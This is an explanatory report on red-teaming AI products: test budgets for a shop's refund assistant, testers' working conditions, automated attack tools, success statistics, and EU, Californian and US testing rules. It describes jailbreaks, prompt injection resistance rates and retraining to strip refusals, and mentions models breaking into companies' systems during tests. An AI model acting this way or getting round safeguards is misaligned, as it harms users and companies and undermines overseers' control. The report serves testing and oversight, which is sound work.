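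Before testing starts, the shop writes down what would stop the launch, such as a single leaked address or any made-up refund story that works twice. If two employees each spend three minutes on every past email to agree on the right answer, the work takes 30 hours. Adding 15 hours for set-up, 40 for attacks and 10 for retesting fixes brings the total to 95 hours, close to the top of the pilot's usual range.

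The shop should retest whenever it changes something the results depended on. If it rewrites the returns policy or the assistant's instructions, it can replay the past emails and the stored attacks. If it adds a tool, raises the refund limit or adds a new source of text, such as product reviews, it should redo the ranking and write new attacks, because the old ones were designed for an assistant with fewer powers. If it starts selling in another country, it should test in another language, and perhaps under different rules on returns.

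The shop should also retest after a suspicious refund, after someone publishes a jailbreak of the underlying model, or when customers start using the assistant for something new, as the law academy's subscribers did. It should run the full set of tests when the provider changes the model or its safeguards, even if the new version is better on average. That change can come without warning. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, companies with assistants built on it needed another model immediately. A company that had already saved its tests could have checked the replacement the same day.

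## The people who do the testing

The shoe shop would get very different results from its 95 hours of testing if it gave them to a fraud investigator rather than to an intern with a list of forbidden words. AI companies publish far more about their test results than about their testers, so some of the best evidence about testers comes from interviews. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do, for *Organization Matters*. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. Most were men in their twenties, and more than half had done the work for less than a year.

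The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through other participants, so the interviews can't show how common any problem is. They are still useful because testers rarely describe in public how their employers respond to bad news.

The two outsourced testers saw themselves as stand-ins for hostile hackers, looking for security bugs in networks and systems, while testers inside technology companies talked more about judging how a system responds and how people react to it. So if the shoe shop asks only for "red-teaming", a security firm might examine the order database thoroughly and never check whether the assistant insults customers.

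Some in-house testers also suggested repairs or worked on them, which Microsoft's red team leaves to the product teams.

### Why findings go nowhere

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then a serious design flaw is expensive to fix, so the people responsible for the launch have a reason not to want to hear about it.

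One outsourced tester's team got into the backend of a weather-forecasting system, paused the sensors linked to it and produced fake disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might make good publicity on social media, but then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. They wanted the blue team (the defenders) to win, although the blue team had no way to fix the flaw. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later.

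Many red teams are too weak to resist this pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern can report a flaw that would delay a launch, but can't make anyone act on it.

Other organisations act on findings but look only for the harms that regulators punish. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Another worked in a team of four that divided up a keyword list and never discussed anything beyond it. Such a test will catch a banned word but miss dangerous medical advice in polite language. An engineer at an online retailer said the aim was to be no worse than "the second least" compliant company on safety.

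Working closely with the developers can also narrow a test. One researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to attack it in ways the developers expect. On a government project, a manager told testers to avoid any method already described online, because the engineers would have fixed the flaw it used. That assumption is risky because a later change to the model can bring an old flaw back.

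Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming earlier, when changes are easier to make. This would probably help, but it wouldn't stop a manager who is determined to launch. For that, testers need to report to someone who can delay the launch and whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

### What each kind of tester finds

One specialist can miss a flaw that is obvious to another. At the shoe shop, for example, testers with each of these skills might find different flaws.

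| Skill | What the tester can do | A flaw the others might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Trace how the parts of the product connect | Changing one digit of an order number brings up another customer's order |
| Machine learning | Write programs that search for inputs the model handles badly | A string of odd characters makes the model ignore its instructions |
| Subject knowledge | Judge whether an attack would work in practice | The assistant pays as soon as a parcel is in the post, even if the box is empty |
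| Languages | Attack the system and judge its replies as a native speaker | The assistant questions doubtful claims in English but accepts them in Spanish |
| Social science | Compare how the system treats different people | Customers who write in broken English get smaller refunds |

One person may have several of these skills, so a small company doesn't necessarily need five testers.

Subject knowledge matters most when harmless and dangerous answers look alike. In cybersecurity, the same program can protect a network or break into one. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) therefore advise companies to agree on what counts as a violation before testing, and to have security experts judge whether a model's code is dangerous. They score the request and the answer separately, so that refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.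 Their employer, Scale AI, sells testing services and has an interest in recommending experts, but the advice is sound, because a tester who can't tell dangerous code from harmless code will raise a lot of false alarms.

Experts can still misjudge ordinary users. One participant in China worked on an AI therapist whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires worked well in clinics, but users became impatient or confused when a chatbot sent them, so the developers shortened the questionnaires.

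People who have experienced a harm may notice things that professionals overlook. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom employers and others often treat as inferior. After 20 minutes of training, they had 45 minutes to get chatbots to express this prejudice. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the model to play such a parent.

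The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Beginners can evidently learn the work quickly, but without a comparison group, the experiment doesn't show that they found more than outsiders would have. The success rate is also generous, because the most common method was to ask the chatbot to play a prejudiced person, and a chatbot that does this on request is less worrying than one that marks down a job applicant unprompted.

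### How instructions shape the results

Even a well-chosen team will mostly look for what its brief describes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026, attempts to measure how much the brief matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define what would count as harm.

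For the experiment, they took five real sets of instructions, one each from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST. They rewrote each set to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one loss of life, and the most specific a particular poison.

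An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them and used them against five models that anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
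| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples had the largest effect, but part of the gap could come from other differences between the five original sets, because examples varied only from set to set. The effect of definitions is uncertain for the same reason.

The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those results are more reliable. More specific instructions could make attacks less successful. Against one well-protected model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm, compared with 5.3% when they named the poison.

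Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21% respectively. Both effects are modest, and the estimates are rough because they cover only three kinds of harm and five models, but the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The pattern held when the researchers used a stronger attacker, but they didn't test human attackers, who can question a poor brief or ignore it.

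If human testers respond to instructions in a similar way, adding more testers with the same brief may help little. Suppose each of the shoe shop's testers has a 30% chance of finding a refund trick that the brief describes and a 2% chance of noticing an address leak that it doesn't mention. Five testers working independently have an 83% chance of finding the trick and a 10% chance of finding the leak. Five more with the same brief raise those chances to 97% and 18%. If the second five get a brief about leaks instead, and their individual chances are reversed, the group has about an 85% chance of finding each flaw.

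In practice, testers share habits and try similar things, so extra testers with the same brief would probably add even less. Extra testers are still useful if the shop wants to know how long one safeguard will hold.

### Testing for child safety

In some fields, the law limits what any tester can do. Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, so a company can't safely test an image generator by trying to produce them. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, advises testers to use lawful content and scenarios instead of illegal ones. A model that refuses every lawful substitute may well refuse the real request too, but the company can't check this, even by hiring more testers.

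The work also needs child-safety specialists, who know how offenders behave, and lawyers, who can work out which risks the team may test directly. A test may produce illegal material by accident, so the company needs a reporting procedure before testing starts. It must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The Tech Coalition has written a reporting template that makes clear when the material came from a test, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect.

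Outside researchers face the same limits. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) made 420 attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and about a third succeeded. It tested six categories of harm in English and French. It left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, so the audit provides no evidence about one of the worst things these products could produce.

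The coalition also warns against judging companies by how many failures they report, because better testers find more. It points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million. The argument is correct, though convenient for an industry group. It is also a good reason for companies to publish the number of attempts and the methods along with the failures.

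### Pay, contracts and psychological harm

Testers who work on such subjects see a lot of disturbing material and often have to write some of it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes red-teaming different from content moderation, because the tester plays the abuser instead of only reading what an abuser wrote. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this distress. In an experiment the paper cites, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even when they communicated with her only by text.

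The Korean experiment measured the effect of a single 45-minute session. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after it. The average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by convention. Participants also felt worse about how others see their group, though their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 wanted more time to test, and participants felt they were protecting others.

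The experiment can't show how long the distress lasts, or whether it builds up in people who do this for a living. Kim and colleagues also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an employer that doesn't screen its testers might see worse reactions.

Their precautions are a good model for employers. Applicants knew about the offensive content in advance and could stop at any time with full pay. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants got a break, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. Only 45 minutes of each 120- to 150-minute session went to testing, as the session also included training, surveys and an interview. Participants received $38 per session, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

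Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers must be able to step away when they need to and get mental health support. OpenAI's guidance on external testing also recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. But most companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal support, and one tester said "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". At another company, men who tested pornographic output complained or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

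Contractors usually have less protection than employees. Qian, Suh and colleagues held design sessions for *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) with 15 people who set tasks for crowdworkers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. Workers wanted specific warnings about disturbing tasks, but those who set the tasks could fear that detailed warnings would put people off. Anyone who would turn down a task because of a warning needs to see that warning.

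A single project can expose many contractors to such material. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, *WIRED* found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as under-18s to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without telling those companies. One round, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. One spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm. Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*.

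In January 2025, a group of contractors filed a class action against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). The six plaintiffs accuse the companies of failing to provide a safe workplace for thousands of independent contractors, who encountered content about suicide, sexual predation and child abuse, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. Workforce Bulletin lists depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder among the alleged injuries. The allegations concern AI training in general, not only red-teaming.

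Evidence on pay also comes mostly from related jobs. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) described people who labelled toxic text so that OpenAI could filter it. More recently, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* drew on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, most of whom wrote prompts or rated answers, and reported that their pay fell for overtime. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection as problems for US data workers. Poor pay can also make tests worse, and a contractor who earns a fixed sum per prompt has little reason to spend long on a difficult one.

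### From weeks to hours

Automation could spare people some of this work and might also save a great deal of time. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for Dreadnode, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that a tool the company built cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT generally require testers to write code. With Dreadnode's tool, the tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses attacks from more than 45 kinds, runs them and scores the results.

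They tried the tool on Llama 4 Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025 and that anyone can download. The agent worked through 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware. It carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 individual attempts, in about three hours without anyone writing code.

That is impressively fast, but the reported 85% success rate is misleading. It matches the 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks, yet only 401 attacks (59.5%) fully succeeded and another 20 partly succeeded. The model refused the other 253, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals.

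Llama 4 Scout was also a fairly easy target. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading downloadable model gave prohibited help on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Three hours with the same tool might find much less in one of these closed models.

The saving in time is also uncertain, because no human team tested the same model for comparison. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full test with their tool takes days, but they didn't check whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. Cutting weeks to days would still be valuable, and it is plausible for the work of writing code and setting up attacks.

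People still had to choose the goals, describe them to the agent and review the results. The review could take longer than the attacks. Checking all 573 findings at three minutes each would take about 29 hours. Skipping the review would be risky because AI judges make mistakes. A person also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Reviewers still have to read disturbing material when testing is automated. The researchers who tested red-teaming instructions used an AI attacker and an AI judge, but they came across stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they examined the results themselves.

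Most of the testers interviewed in China had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and some complained that the tools were inaccurate. Much stronger automated attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, have appeared since, so the testers' doubts about automated attacks are probably out of date, but their doubts about automated judgement are harder to dismiss. A tool like Dreadnode's might shorten the 40 hours planned for attacks at the shoe shop, but the shop's employees would still need 30 hours to agree on the right answers to past emails.

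## What laws and agreements require of providers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whom to hire as testers and how long to give them. The most detailed official guidance on those decisions is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, which EU law describes as posing "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted the chapter and expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

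### What the Code asks for

Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of human control over a model. They run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The table shows what they promise to give the people who carry out the full assessment.

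| Resource | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable backgrounds include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and past results |
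| Computing | Enough for long runs, several runs at once and repeats |
| Staff and engineering | Adequate staffing, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is |
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, for example at least 20 business days |

Two of these promises, on computing and on refusals, deal with problems that held back the outside tests of GPT-5.5.

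The suggested qualifications fit researchers better than attackers. Someone who is very good at jailbreaks but has published nothing would qualify only with three years' relevant work, or if a company accepted their record as equivalent. The list is only indicative, so companies can still hire such people. They can also decide how many testers are enough, because the Code gives no number.

Signatories that rely on safeguards agree to red-team them, for example by trying jailbreaks or retraining the model to remove its refusals. The more the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they have to test that safeguard. By that rule, Fable 5's safeguards needed a great deal of testing, since only they kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

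Testers must also be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting the most out of a model. This is probably the hardest commitment to check, because a company can't easily find out how good an attacker such as a foreign intelligence service is at using language models.

The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, only as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a company can argue that a familiar test needs less time. The period also covers everything from designing a test to analysing the results. The Code doesn't specify how many of those days testers should have with a nearly finished model, so a company could give them an early checkpoint for 19 days and the final version for one.

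Few evaluators get that long. The longest recent access that miclchen found, METR's for GPT-5, apparently began exactly 20 business days before the launch.

### Outside testing and its exceptions

Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, with the same kinds of access, information, time and resources. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. This rule makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test or to see early which results will look bad.

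The first of two exceptions to outside testing covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "reference model", which has normally been through the full assessment. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities. It must also create no materially different way of causing harm and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions. New flagship models, which most need outside testing, normally couldn't because they would score higher.

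The second exception is for a company that looks early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This exception is easier to abuse, because the company sets the terms. If it insists on a veto over publication and allows three days for testing, good evaluators may turn it down.

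It is also unclear who counts as qualified. In June 2026, 11 months after the Code was published, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how well qualified outside evaluators should be (*Call for participants*, 2026). In the meantime, companies had to work out much of the answer themselves.

### How far the Code binds a provider

Signing the Code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of these models to evaluate them, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta declined to in July 2025, has to show compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the chapter to influence practice outside Europe too, as a minimum standard.

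The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

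Giving an evaluator five days instead of 20 doesn't automatically break the law. The Commission would have to show that the company's whole assessment fell short of the Act, and the company could reply that its evaluators already had their tests ready. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only four months, too short a time to know how strictly it will read the guideline.

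The Commission should at least be able to find out how much testing was done. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must send it a report before release that includes outside evaluations. They must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. Assessing these reports properly takes expert staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led its drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI research.

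### AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Its first version dates from December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need at least the freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

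The last condition differs most from the Code's list of resources. An evaluator with four weeks and a helpful-only model is still not independent if the developer can rewrite the conclusions. OpenAI's power to approve its assessors' publications would be hard to reconcile with this condition if the company used it for more than protecting secrets and correcting errors.

Under AEF-1, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". The Code gives the same figure but applies it to more cases. An evaluator can cite AEF-1 in a negotiation, but no law requires a developer to agree.

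Adan and colleagues object that organisations that already had the necessary resources drafted most standards of this kind, including AEF-1. Britain and Singapore led a 2025 international test of AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. The automated graders were least reliable in Kiswahili. Twenty days of access would not have been enough for the Kenyan team to repeat the test later. It would have needed its own access to the models, computing power and funding that lasts longer than one project.

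### SB 53, a law about disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

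SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. A company that gave outsiders no access could comply by disclosing that, as long as it met the other requirements. This is a weakness, but disclosure puts little burden on companies and can make other rules work better. If companies also had to publish the number of testers, days and hours, customers and regulators could compare companies' testing without piecing the figures together from system cards.

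### How OpenAI puts the rules into practice

OpenAI (2026) published a single document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover both the European Code and SB 53. It deals with risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

Before release, OpenAI runs inexpensive tests that it can repeat on every model. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher level of risk. To check the results, it also considers evidence from expert red-teamers, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations. It treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't release the model without more safeguards.

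For cyberattacks, it divides models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives attackers roughly what they could find in public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical under a separate policy, would probably belong in Tier 3.

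OpenAI's framework is much vaguer about outside testing. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may" include independent evaluators, and it sets no minimum number of days, testers or computing hours. However, this is only a public summary of OpenAI's safety framework for Europe, and the full version may contain stricter commitments. The Code, by contrast, requires outside evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies.

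OpenAI also departs from the Code's emphasis on testing before release in its approach to manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with problems such as influence operations. That is reasonable for a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, which a test of one model can't reproduce, but less convincing for one-to-one persuasion, which researchers can measure in an experiment before launch.

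After release, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. New models appear so often that it could use this exception repeatedly while the older model stays on sale. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

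### Voluntary promises in the United States

A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give security agencies access to models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. The full 30 days include about 21 working days, roughly as long as the European guideline suggests for evaluators.

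The government could still pressure companies in other ways. Later that month it used export controls against Fable 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Companies may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with the White House on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, which develops models and sells other companies' models, did not sign. The task force responsible for the accord began work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

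The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

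The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are probably a response to the summer's incidents, in which models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Promising internal teams changes little at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have them. Outside auditors could change more if they get enough access.

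The published commitments set a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, and they don't specify the auditor's qualifications, access or time with a model. A company would meet the deadline whether its auditor attacked the safeguards for a month or spent a week checking that the company followed its own procedures. The standards due in January are internal, so each company could set a different minimum.

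The deadline is tight. The companies had 19 working days from the meeting to the end of the year, excluding Christmas Day. The European Code's example of a search for evaluators takes 20 working days, before any testing starts. Companies in a hurry will probably hire firms they already work with, which saves time, but those firms may be less willing to criticise them.

A good contract between the developer and the evaluator could prevent some of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator. It suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. It also warns that a developer can undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluators' notes and records. Companies don't have to publish these contracts, but doing so would show whether they have hired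 an auditor or just a consultant.

### What deployers owe

The European Code and SB 53 apply to companies that develop models. A company that uses AI has separate duties under the AI Act if its system is high-risk, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The shoe shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks the shop's job applicants would be.

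A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, and make sure the data it enters are relevant. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the supplier. Public bodies and some companies, such as those that use AI to score people's credit, must first assess how the system could affect people's rights.

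None of this requires a deployer to red-team. The Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for testing it, but "provider" has a broader meaning there than "model provider". If the shop commissions a hiring tool built on someone else's model and uses it under its own name, the shop is probably the tool's provider and has to make sure someone tests it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check which date now applies to its system. It has good reason to test before then anyway, because a hiring tool that rejects good applicants does harm even if the law doesn't apply yet.

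### Fixed minimums or case-by-case judgement

The main reason for a legal minimum testing time is that the company deciding how long to test loses sales while it waits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which choose whether to invite evaluators and often pay them. A legal minimum would spare evaluators from having to ask for more time and risk not being invited again.

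A minimum testing period before release would also protect careful companies from less careful competitors, because they would all have to wait. Before the Code, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that industry standards or regulation could set such a minimum, and a report by the NTIA, a US government agency, cites their proposal.

Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The comparison is fair, although financial auditors have an easier job in one respect, because last year's accounts are fixed, while an AI system can gain new abilities during an audit.

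AI companies prefer to decide case by case. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be "fit-for-purpose". This position is convenient for the Forum's members, but there is a good argument for it. The number of days is a poor measure of how much a test can find, since a team with its tests ready may learn more in a week than an unprepared team learns in a month. A rigid minimum number of days could also delay an update that fixes a vulnerability to a dangerous jailbreak, and companies might treat a 20-day minimum as enough for a model that needs 60 days.

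These objections are convincing for small updates but much less so for a model more capable than any the company has released before, because evaluators may need new tests for it. For such models, 20 business days of testing would be a sensible legal default, and the evaluator, not the developer, should have the right to accept less. Evaluators should have a nearly final version for a good part of that time, so that developers can't use it up on an early checkpoint. Urgent safety repairs should be exempt, with testing afterwards.

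The choice of 20 days rather than 15 or 30 is harder to defend. To choose well, regulators would need to know how much evaluators find in the fourth week that they missed in the first three, but evaluators rarely publish results by week.

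## What hours of testing and zero findings can show

A four-week test that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it included 10,000 attempts than if it included ten, and there is a simple way to calculate how much stronger.

### The rule of three

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result becomes less likely as *p* increases, and its probability is 5% when (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

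Under the rule of three, if *n* attempts all fail, 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit on the success rate. This means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a success. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that also depends on how strong the system seemed before the test.

If the shoe shop replays 300 past emails and the assistant answers them all correctly, the limit on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. The rule works well here because past emails are a fair sample of what customers write.

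Finding nothing in 2,000 attempts is compatible with very different levels of risk. All 2,000 submissions to the private bug bounty for Fable 5 failed, so the highest plausible success rate is about 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. If the true rate were ten times lower, the same attacker would succeed only 14% of the time, and the bounty would probably still have found nothing.

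The same reasoning applies to hours if successes would come at a steady average rate. Contestants in the public bounty spent about 1,000 hours attacking an older model behind similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, so the limit is three per 1,000 hours. After release, 250 people each attacking the model for one 40-hour week would spend 10,000 hours, and at that limit they could be expected to find up to 30 universal jailbreaks.

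The true rate of universal jailbreaks could be zero, but more testing is a slow way to show that it is low. Testers would need to spend 30,000 hours without finding one to lower the upper limit to one per 10,000 hours. That is about 17 years of full-time work for one person, and roughly 27 times the hours Anthropic reported for Fable 5.

### Many attempts against a good defence

A defence that nearly always works can still fail against a persistent attacker. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attempts. If attempts were independent, the defence would have a 98% chance of withstanding 10 in a row, an 81% chance of withstanding 100 and a 12% chance of withstanding 1,000. Half of attackers would succeed within about 330 attempts.

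Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers differ in skill. These departures from the calculation don't all push the risk in the same direction.

| What happens in practice | Real risk compared with the calculation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testers submit many versions of a few ideas | Could be higher | If 2,000 submissions contain only 100 separate ideas, the limit is nearer 3% than 0.15% |
| Attackers learn from their failures | Higher | Later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones |
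| Attackers have more skill, or newer models to help them | Higher | The test measured a weaker opponent |
| Testers can see which safeguard blocked them | Lower | Most attackers have to guess |
| Some requests almost never work | Lower for an attacker who wants one particular thing | Repeating a hopeless request adds little |
| The provider bans accounts and repairs flaws | Lower | Attackers get fewer tries, and old methods stop working |

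Sharing also matters, though it changes the number of successes more than the chance of the first one.

A limit can also apply only to the kind of attack tested. GPT-Red's 16,600 failed emails to OpenAI's dots agents put an upper limit of about one in 5,500 on the success rate of similar attacks, but they are weak evidence about attacks by a person who poses as a colleague, as some of the human testers did.

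### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as attackers, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests. An average success rate is a poor starting point. Suppose a model complies with half of all harmful requests 10% of the time, and with the other half once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who tried each request 100 times would get answers to nearly all of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. Extrapolating from the average rate of about 5%, as if it applied to every request, would predict answers to more than 99%.

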